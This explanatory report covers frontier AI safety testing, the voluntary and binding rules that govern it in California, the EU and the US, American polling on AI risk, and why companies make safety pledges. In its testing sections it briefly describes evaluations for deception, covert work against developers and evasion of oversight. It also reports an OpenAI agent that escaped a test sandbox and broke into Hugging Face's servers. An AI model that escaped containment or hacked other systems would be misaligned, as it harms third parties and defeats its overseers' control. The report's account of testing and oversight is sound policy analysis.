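# Public pressure, voluntary safety testing of frontier AI, and binding regulation

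## What is frontier AI safety testing, and when is it voluntary?

Frontier AI safety testing, also called evaluation, measures what the most capable AI models can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards hold, with attention to severe harms such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that escape their developers' control. The companies that build the models do much of the testing, and specialist firms and a few government institutes do some. Whether testing is voluntary depends on the jurisdiction. No US federal law requires developers to test their models or give them to others for testing. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but each company writes its own. In the European Union, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

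A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so models drop out of the class as better ones arrive. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted a similar definition in a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text of the pledge in the policy archive AGORA, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

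That is good enough for a pledge, but a legislature needs a threshold that a company can check for itself, and both California and the EU based theirs on computing power. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. Under the AI Act provision in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes "high impact capabilities" in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and a threshold based on it becomes outdated quickly because better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less computing. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under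 AI Act* lists the EU threshold as under review, and California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the state's definitions.

The United States instead created a voluntary scheme through Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber ability. The order does not publicly define the term, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

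### What the tests look for

Some tests check for dangerous capabilities by measuring whether a model could give someone real help with a cyberattack or with a biological or chemical weapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, these subjects are the core work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. To measure what a model can do, testers have to get past its refusals. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but it is little evidence of what the model knows, which a determined attacker might still reach. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent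 agency.

A capable model may also do things that nobody told it to do. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, an account of the Seoul summit, lists the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deception or autonomous replication, among possible severe risks. To test for such behaviour, an evaluator gives the model a task in which it could cheat, conceal something or exceed its permissions, and then examines what it did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, explained why scoring is difficult in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), using the example of an agent (a model that carries out many-step tasks on its own) that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight, and an evaluator who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake along the way.

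To test safeguards, an evaluator leaves them on and tries to defeat them, known as red-teaming, or checks whether the developer's monitoring would notice misbehaviour. One evaluator can do several of these jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 programme in which Apollo Research will look for OpenAI models that could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and assess whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would catch them. Transluce, another of the four firms, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

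Developers tie these measurements to decisions in a safety framework, a company document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks, explain how they had chosen their thresholds, and give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. This condition is demanding, because "serious help with a bioweapon" does not work as a threshold until someone has specified what help, to whom, and compared with what.

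### One model from training to release

An imaginary Californian company with more than $500 million in revenue has developed a model called Heron. The company's framework contains one biological threshold. If Heron can guide a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology through producing a dangerous virus, the company will not release the model without extra safeguards.

Testing can begin while Heron is still in training. The developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can run the biology test on each. The Seoul signatories committed to assessing risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Outsiders can also work at this stage if the company gives them access. ITPro reports that under the OpenAI programme, Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run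 of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's engineers use Heron to write code and run experiments, perhaps long before any customer sees it. A model can already do damage at this stage, and even during a test, so tests done just before a public release come too late to prevent such accidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, which led to the lawsuit reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

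The law also treats the internal stage differently. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so using Heron inside the company triggers no public report. Instead, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. That summary is exempt from the public-records law.

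A government institute may also test a model shortly before release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Heron met the classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 and its maker took part in the scheme, the government would ask for access for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, received the model. CAISI's agreements also provide for testing after release.

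Each possible tester has a weakness. The developer knows Heron best but has a financial stake in the result. An outside evaluator has more distance, but the Associated Press observed that companies can limit its access or stop using it. Some evaluators may also depend on developers' money. That worry is one reason the Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors. A government institute can test in classified settings, which matters for weapons, but its budget may be small. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

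### From a company's own policy to a regulator's order

"Voluntary" and "binding" are the ends of a scale with several steps between them. Where an arrangement falls on it depends on who must test, who sees the result, who can stop the model, and what happens after a breach.

| Step | Who must test? | Who sees the result? | Who can stop the model? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
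| Company's own policy | The company, by its own choice | Whoever the company tells | The company | Reputation; possibly a suit for deception |
| Joint pledge | Each signatory, by its word | The public in part; governments in more detail | The company | Reputation; possibly a suit for deception |
| Signed agreement with a government tester | Nobody by law; the tester examines what the developer supplies | The tester, other agencies and the developer | The company | No announced penalty |
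| Legal duty to publish and follow one's own policy (California) | The developer, as its policy provides | The public in summary; a state office for internal use | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Legal duty to be tested (EU) | The developer; also the Commission, if it asks for access | The Commission | The company, unless the Commission steps in | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
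| Regulator's power to stop a model (EU) | As for the EU duty to be tested | The Commission | The Commission | The same fine for defying a measure |

A joint pledge gives companies shared wording and an audience for promises they might have made alone. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to share more with governments. The signatories of another joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

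Voluntary safety promises can still have legal consequences. No law required many of OpenAI's safety promises, but California's attorney general sued the company in November 2026, alleging that those promises were deceptive. The suit is based on public nuisance and a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the attorney general wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the state wins, a company that breaks its safety promises may face more legal risk than one that made none.

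A signed agreement gives a government tester access to a model, often before release, but gives CAISI no power beyond that. NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no permanent legal basis. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models. The public learns little from this arrangement. The White House finalised the order's testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence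 (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research.

California's law builds on material the companies had already produced. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable accountability. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and must release summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. But the developer chooses the thresholds. It must describe its approach to using third-party assessors but doesn't have to use any. It can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

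When testing is mandatory, a developer cannot decline it. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer simply for failing to give it access to a model for an evaluation. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the fine could reach 3% of that, or $600 million. However, the duty applies only when the Commission requests access, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* names technical discussions with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice".

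The strongest power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, under which the Commission can have a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. None of these measures requires Heron's maker to get a permit before launch, so the power falls short of licensing. Under the same article, if a provider voluntarily offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

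### Promising to test and promising to act

If the biology test shows that Heron can guide the undergraduate, a company that promised only to test has kept its promise and can still release Heron immediately.

The Seoul text separates the two undertakings. In paragraphs I and II, the signatories agree to assess risks and check whether a model has breached their thresholds. Paragraph IV alone commits them to proceed only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all. Even under that paragraph, the company makes the judgments, so Heron's maker decides where the threshold lies, whether the result crosses it, and whether a new filter has brought the risk back down. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly.

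Making a company's promise legally enforceable helps only as far as the promise is specific. California can penalise Heron's maker for ignoring its own biological threshold because the company's framework contains one. If the company had promised only to "consider appropriate measures", the attorney general would have far less to enforce. The European system relies less on the company's wording, since the Commission can evaluate the model and require mitigation based on its own assessment of the danger.

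A promise to act on test results also gives the company a reason to prefer a weak test, because a bad result can now delay a launch. If the test misses what Heron can do, the company can release the model without breaking its promise to hold it back.

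## How worried is the public, and what does it want done?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and large majorities say in polls that they want safety rules and independent testing. Yet hardly anyone names AI when asked for the country's most important problem. Poll reports often conflate whether people are worried, whether they want regulation, whether they would accept slower progress to get it, and whether the issue affects how they vote. Companies and legislators can safely ignore public worry, at least for a while, if it doesn't change how people vote.

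### What people are worried about

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 U.S. adults in late June 2026, 52% said that AI's growing role in everyday life worried them more than it excited them. When Pew first asked, in 2021, the share was 37% (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years. Concern kept rising among adults under 30, and a majority of them (55%) are now more concerned than excited for the first time.

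Pew asked about AI in daily life, so its results don't distinguish people who fear for their jobs from people who fear that a model will escape its developer's control. Jobs are clearly a large part of the worry. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

A poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked about concerns closer to the dangers that frontier testing is meant to catch. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to *Most Americans say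 AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Respondents could have rated every goal this highly, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

Chapman University questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026 for its yearly survey of American fears, and 51.9% said they were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, and harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh. 2026 was the first year in which Chapman included questions specifically about AI, so the ranking is no evidence that the fear is new or growing. The Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* presents the result as AI's first appearance in the top ten.

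### Did the incidents of summer 2026 raise concern?

Nobody can yet say whether public opinion has changed. To measure a change, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question before and after, and the series that repeated their questions either stopped too early or asked about something else.

Pew's series is the best suited to tracking public concern over time, but its latest interviews ended on 28 June, before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. AP-NORC's interviews took place after the break-in, but Labow gives no earlier result for the "too fast" question, so concern may have been just as high in the spring.

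Two other survey series have results from after June. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports in mid-September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The question was repeated and the rise is real, but it concerns jobs, and much else happened in those twelve months besides the July break-in. Marquette University Law School has asked since January whether the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits. More than 70% said they did in its poll of 1,076 adults on 22–29 July, and Butler, in *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living*, reports that public doubt has been high all year. People who object to data centres because of their water use would have no reason to change their answer after an AI agent attacked a company's servers.

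### Rules, and the price of having them

The most useful survey on safety rules is Gallup's 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The sponsor had no obvious interest in finding that people would accept delay, so the result is more credible than the same number would be from a group campaigning for a pause.

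There are still reasons to discount this result a little. The question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen bank details could have chosen the same answer as someone who fears AI-designed weapons. It also mentioned maintaining rules without naming any, and Vigers and Lall point out that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind.

The tradeoff was vague too. "More slowly" sounds like a smaller sacrifice than letting another country get ahead, and 79% of the same respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people must therefore accept slower development and also want the United States to lead. Neither question required a choice between a safety rule and the American lead, though opponents of regulation usually describe the choice that way. So the survey is good evidence that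 Americans accept some delay in principle, but weak evidence of how much they would accept.

Support for regulation predates the current generation of models and extends beyond the United States. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 large countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and another survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. Axios also cautions that people who want regulation do not necessarily trust politicians and officials to get it right.

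### Who should do the testing?

Gallup's 2025 survey also asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Respondents most often chose independent experts (72%), followed by the government (48%) and each company (37%). These shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently pick more than one answer, and many seem to have wanted several kinds of tester.

Among respondents, 54% said the government should write the rules, 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company make its own. A joint pledge like the one in Seoul is therefore closer to what the public says it wants than a company's own safety framework is. The first two answers can overlap, though, so some respondents may have wanted a shared industry code as well as a law.

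Distrust of companies helps explain the preference for outsiders. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,007 adults in May 2025 and found that 31% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, with only 3% choosing "a lot". That 31% was up from 21% in 2023. The question covers any business that uses AI, so it is a rough guide to opinion of the few companies that build frontier models.

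The survey company Verasight asked about testing laws directly in a newer poll of 1,690 adults, which it ran at its own expense on 18–19 June 2026. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share supported requiring companies to disclose their test results.

Gallup's 72% and Verasight's 89% support for independent testing come from differently worded questions, put to different panels a year apart, so the 17-point gap should not be read as a rise in support. Gallup gave people a list of possible testers, and those who didn't tick independent experts were not necessarily against them. Verasight described one sensible-sounding requirement and asked whether people supported or opposed it. Respondents with no real opinion tend to agree with a proposal put to them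 that way, and Verasight's four answers on the disclosure question add up to 100%, with nobody undecided. Still, a large majority wanted independent testers under both wordings, which makes this one of the firmer findings in the field.

Support for government power depends much more on the wording, even within a single poll. Verasight found that 80% favoured letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". The quoted phrase means the risk has already been established. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, only 49% chose the government, while 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Real disputes over a test result are much more likely to resemble this second question, because the developer will usually contest the finding.

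Many people also have no view on particular disputes. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose the company. Yet in another national survey that month, by Gallup, 68% of adults described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI.

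Opinion splits further when a poll offers several possible overseers. When Just Capital, a non-profit that rates large companies, asked who should monitor AI safety, the most popular choice was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but only 23% chose it. An industry coalition had 18% support overall and 29% among people who use AI daily, so support for self-regulation may grow if daily use keeps spreading.

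Pollsters can reduce uninformed answers by briefing respondents first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents on both the benefits of AI and the worries about it, including the possibility that bad actors could use it to take down energy grids. Such a survey indicates what people might think after hearing a debate, but it is a poorer guide to the current pressure on senators, which comes from people who haven't been briefed.

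Many people are also suspicious of rules that the industry drafts for itself. In Verasight's poll, 43% said the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 15% said both equally.

### How opinion divides by party

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but majorities of both parties give the same answers on safety. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap was smaller in Gallup's poll, where 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping rules even if AI developed more slowly. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. They differed more on other priorities, with Democrats more concerned about the environment and Republicans about growth and competition with China.

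Neither party has turned this agreement into an advantage. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, while 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of the 12 subjects on Pew's list. (The drop from 51% to 39% between July and September is no sign that the parties won anyone over, because Pew asked which party people agreed with and AP-NORC asked which they trusted to do a better job.)

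A candidate could see these numbers as an opportunity, since most voters have no party loyalty to overcome on AI. The numbers could equally mean that few voters remember anything either party has said about it.

### Did AI change votes in the 2026 midterms?

The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. AI's importance in that election looks very small or very large depending on the question asked.

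Before the election, Gallup (2026) and Daniller and colleagues let people answer in their own words, and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff what they thought would matter to voters. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what drove their choice. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, presented the result at a webinar, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) relies on the exit poll, a survey of thousands of voters on election day and in the weeks before.

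| Source | Who answered | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 1,001 adults, May 2026 | Most important problem facing the country, in their own words | 1% or less named computers or technology, as in every month since November 2025 |
| Daniller and colleagues | 2,779 registered voters, July 2026 | The one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, in their own words | Below the 4% needed to appear in the results |
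| Punchbowl News | Senior congressional staff, April 2026 | The three issues that would matter most to voters | 6% named AI or data centres |
| Mills | Cygnal's respondents, after the election | What drove their vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |
| CBS News | Exit-poll voters, November 2026 | Whether AI data centres were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half |

In the first four rows, AI is compared with other issues and ranks below the cost of living. The exit poll let voters call any number of things a major factor, and nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major one, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026), so "over half" for AI is less impressive than it sounds. People also report more fear of AI when a survey names it. In April 2026, AI's effect on politics came third on Chapman's list of fears, but 1%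 of Gallup's respondents that month volunteered computers or technology as the country's main problem.

One much-quoted set of exit-poll figures doesn't show whether voters are worried about AI. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's figures for voters' top concern, led by the economy at 39% and democracy at 32%. The six concerns listed add up to 100%, so voters probably had no AI option to choose.

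The exit-poll question also concerned data centres, which people oppose for reasons that have little to do with safety testing. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. The respondents who came closest to calling for safety testing were the 13% who expressed distrust of AI or its industry, one of whom wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment.

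Concern about AI overlaps with opposition to data centres. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters opposed having a data centre nearby. For many people, a data centre may be the only part of the AI industry they can vote on. Data centres were on the ballot in 41 local contests in November, and the side opposing development won 40.

It is harder to show that this opposition helped elect anyone to Congress. In the August survey, 48% of opponents of data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, so it cannot be explained simply by Democrats disliking data centres more. But a single survey of voting intentions cannot show whether people opposed data centres before they decided how to vote. Trump loudly supported data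 centres, so some voters may have turned against them because they had already turned against him.

Journalists disagreed about how much AI mattered in the midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races, and several winning Democrats, including Ohio's senator-elect Sherrod Brown, had made it central to their campaigns. CBS News (2026), in its analysis of the exit poll, attributed the Democratic victory to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump, and did not mention AI. The CBS explanation fits the rankings better. AI may have had a small effect in places with a proposed data centre, but there is no good evidence that concern about dangerous models decided a federal race.

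The public gives AI low priority but is not indifferent to it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers, according to Buchanan. Voting for a testing law would therefore be popular, but politicians have so far had little reason to expect to lose votes if they let one fail.

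## Why do companies make safety promises before the law requires them?

A company that promises to test its AI models for dangerous abilities has to spend money and time on the tests, and a bad result can delay a product. Developers have repeatedly made such promises since 2023, when several made commitments at the White House, although voters have shown little sign of punishing politicians who let an AI law fail. Economists who studied older industries have an explanation that doesn't depend on angry voters. They argue that a company can gain if its promise makes a law less likely, even if the law was never very likely. A promise can also help a company hire researchers, win customers or defend itself in court, and some of the people who make these promises believe in them.

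### Six motives for one promise

The motives are hard to separate because a single promise can serve several at once. But different motives would lead companies to act differently when circumstances change, and outsiders can look for those differences.

| Motive | What a company with this motive would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling a law | Promise most when a law looks possible, recruit the whole industry, and lobby against the law | It keeps paying for the promise after the threat has gone |
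| Shaping a law | Ask for rules that resemble its own practice | It opposes a law that copies its own practice |
| Reassuring customers and investors | Advertise practices that buyers can see and compare | It keeps up costly practices that buyers ignore |
| Recruiting staff | Adopt practices that sought-after researchers ask about | It drops such a practice while still competing hard for those researchers |
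| Limiting liability | Match common industry practice and ask for legal protection in return | It supports full liability even for companies that comply with the rules |
| Sincere concern | Accept costs that nobody outside can see | It abandons the practice once it becomes expensive |

A company that expects a law has more to gain from influencing its wording than from resisting it. If legislators copy what the company already does, the company complies from the first day while its rivals have to catch up. California's SB 53 turned companies' own safety frameworks into a legal duty, although that doesn't prove that any company wrote its framework to influence the law.

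Attracting customers is probably a weaker motive than companies suggest. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, notes evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility. A bank that lets an AI agent into its computer systems has more reason to care about safety than someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday, so this motive should matter most in sales to businesses.

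King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes membership of an industry scheme as a form of insurance against liability. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed commonly accepted practice and so was not negligent. But a promise can also give a plaintiff something to sue over, as in California's suit against OpenAI. One sign of the liability motive would be a company asking for protection from lawsuits in return for following safety rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues against such protection. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. This is only weak evidence against the liability motive at Anthropic, because a company risks little by taking a position on a law that doesn't yet exist.

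Companies sometimes promise to do things they already have business reasons to do. The economist Lyon, in *Green firms bearing gifts*, gives one possible explanation for voluntary environmental action as pollution being a symptom of waste, so that cleaning up also saves money. AI developers similarly have ordinary business reasons to test their models. Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already do so before release and that it would be "insane" not to. A promise only to test is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives, while a promise to hold back a profitable model is stronger evidence, particularly if the company later has to keep it.

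Sincere concern is the hardest motive to establish, because a calculating company would act the same way whenever outsiders were watching. Better evidence would be a sacrifice that outsiders learned of only by accident, such as a long delay to a model that nobody knew existed. Sincere concern can also exist alongside other motives. An executive may honestly fear dangerous AI and also believe that a badly designed law would make things worse.

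### How a pledge can forestall a law

Forestalling regulation means acting voluntarily so that a law becomes less likely or less strict. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the standard economic account. In its model, consumers who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, and they do so only if the law would benefit them enough to justify the time and money involved. If companies cut pollution voluntarily, a law would add less benefit, and the campaign may no longer be worthwhile.

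Forestalling a law is not always bad for the public. Suppose a pollution law would be worth 30 to the public and the campaign for it would cost them 10, leaving them 20 better off if they won. If companies voluntarily make an improvement worth 21, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost, so people don't campaign. The public ends up 21 better off instead of 20, and the companies avoid the last part of the clean-up.

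The result is much worse for the public when people find it hard to organise. If the campaign costs 25, companies need to offer an improvement worth only a little over 5. AI ranks low among voters' concerns, which would make a campaign for a safety law hard to organise, so on this account developers could prevent one with a small improvement. The reasoning also depends on the public being able to tell what a voluntary measure is worth. The public loses out if a pledge that only looks valuable stops a campaign.

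Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used rising membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases in response. This supports the theory but doesn't isolate the companies' motive. Places with more conservationists probably also have more customers, employees and neighbours who complain about pollution, and a company might clean up to satisfy them.

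The decision looks simpler from the companies' side. In another invented example, a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 40. A joint pledge would cut that chance to 25%, and the expected cost to 25. The pledge saves the industry 15 on average, so any pledge costing less than 15 pays. In general, a pledge pays when

cost of pledge < (chance of law without pledge − chance with pledge) × cost of law.

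In this example, a pledge costing 10 leaves the industry 5 better off, even though the law was already more likely to fail than to pass and may still pass after the pledge. The public gets only a tenth of the spending that the law would have required.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether such a modest pledge could reduce support for a law. They ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary industry effort and asked again. The effort was either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all companies or only half of them took part.

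Modest efforts reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one did. In simulations Malhotra reports, supporters of regulation prevailed 68% of the time if companies did nothing. When the whole industry took part, a deep effort cut that to 4% and a shallow one to 16%. Companies could therefore get most of the political benefit from a weak pledge if every company signed it.

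These results come from surveys about packaging, and a simulated political contest leaves out much of what happens in a legislature. Dana and Nadler (2019) also found the opposite effect in two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs, where public support for legislation could go up when companies announced a change. The two results may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice the companies had adopted, whereas Malhotra and his colleagues asked about much stricter ones. A pledge could make people more willing to support a law that requires what the company pledged and less willing to support a stricter one. For AI, that would mean more support for laws like California's, which hold a company to its own safety policy, and less for laws that let a regulator set the policy.

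### Why each company would rather let the others pay

The sums so far are for an industry that acts as a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that the invented industry consists of five equal companies. The law would cost each company 20, and the pledge would cost each 2, or 10 in total. If all five keep the pledge, each saves 15% of 20, or 3, for a net gain of 1.

Suppose one company signs the pledge but quietly does nothing. If each company's effort accounts for 3 of the 15 percentage points, the chance of a law rises only from 25% to 28%. The idle company saves the 2 it would have spent and loses 0.6 in higher expected regulatory costs, so it comes out 2.4 ahead, compared with 1 if it had kept its promise. The other four companies have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the pledge achieves nothing and each company misses out on the gain of 1. Economists call this free riding,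 or enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

A dominant company has less reason to free-ride. If one company made up 80% of the industry, the law would cost it 80 and the 15-point reduction would be worth 12 to it, so it could pay for the entire pledge alone and still gain. King and Lenox expected large chemical companies such as Du Pont to reason this way, and found that bigger and better-known companies joined their industry's scheme more often.

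It is easy to notice when a company hasn't signed a commitment, and Malhotra's experiments suggest that the whole industry loses much of the political benefit when some companies don't take part. Poor performance is much harder to see, which leads to two problems discussed in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). In adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide join in order to look like the rest. In moral hazard, members make less effort after joining because nobody can check their work. When an industry is under threat, many companies should therefore sign, but their performance should be uneven.

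The motive also weakens when a law becomes less likely. Suppose an election produces a legislature uninterested in the subject, and the chance of a law falls from 40% to 10%. If the pledge still removes the same proportion of the risk, it cuts the chance to 6.25%, which saves just 3.75, but it still costs 10. Companies that signed only to forestall the law now have a reason to spend less on keeping their promise, though they may leave it on their websites. The motive is also weaker when a law is nearly certain, because a pledge can no longer do much to prevent it and companies do better to lobby over the details. So pledges made for this reason should appear when a law is possible but avoidable, and the best time to test them is a year or two after politicians have lost interest.

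### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a more hopeful account of why safety promises spread. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition makes its rivals follow. He distinguishes this from racing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

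If adopting a safety practice helps a company recruit talented researchers, the company gets that benefit itself. This avoids the free-rider problem that arises when companies try to forestall a law, since their success benefits every company, including those that did nothing. The recruiting incentive also doesn't depend on politicians threatening regulation, and it should last after public attention has moved elsewhere.

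There is little evidence beyond Amodei's testimony. He is well placed to hear why people accept his job offers, but the story makes his company look good, and he names neither the practices nor the rivals. A rival may also be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz adds that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so their explanations may lead other companies to overestimate how much the practice matters. He still likes the dynamic and thinks its effects are usually good.

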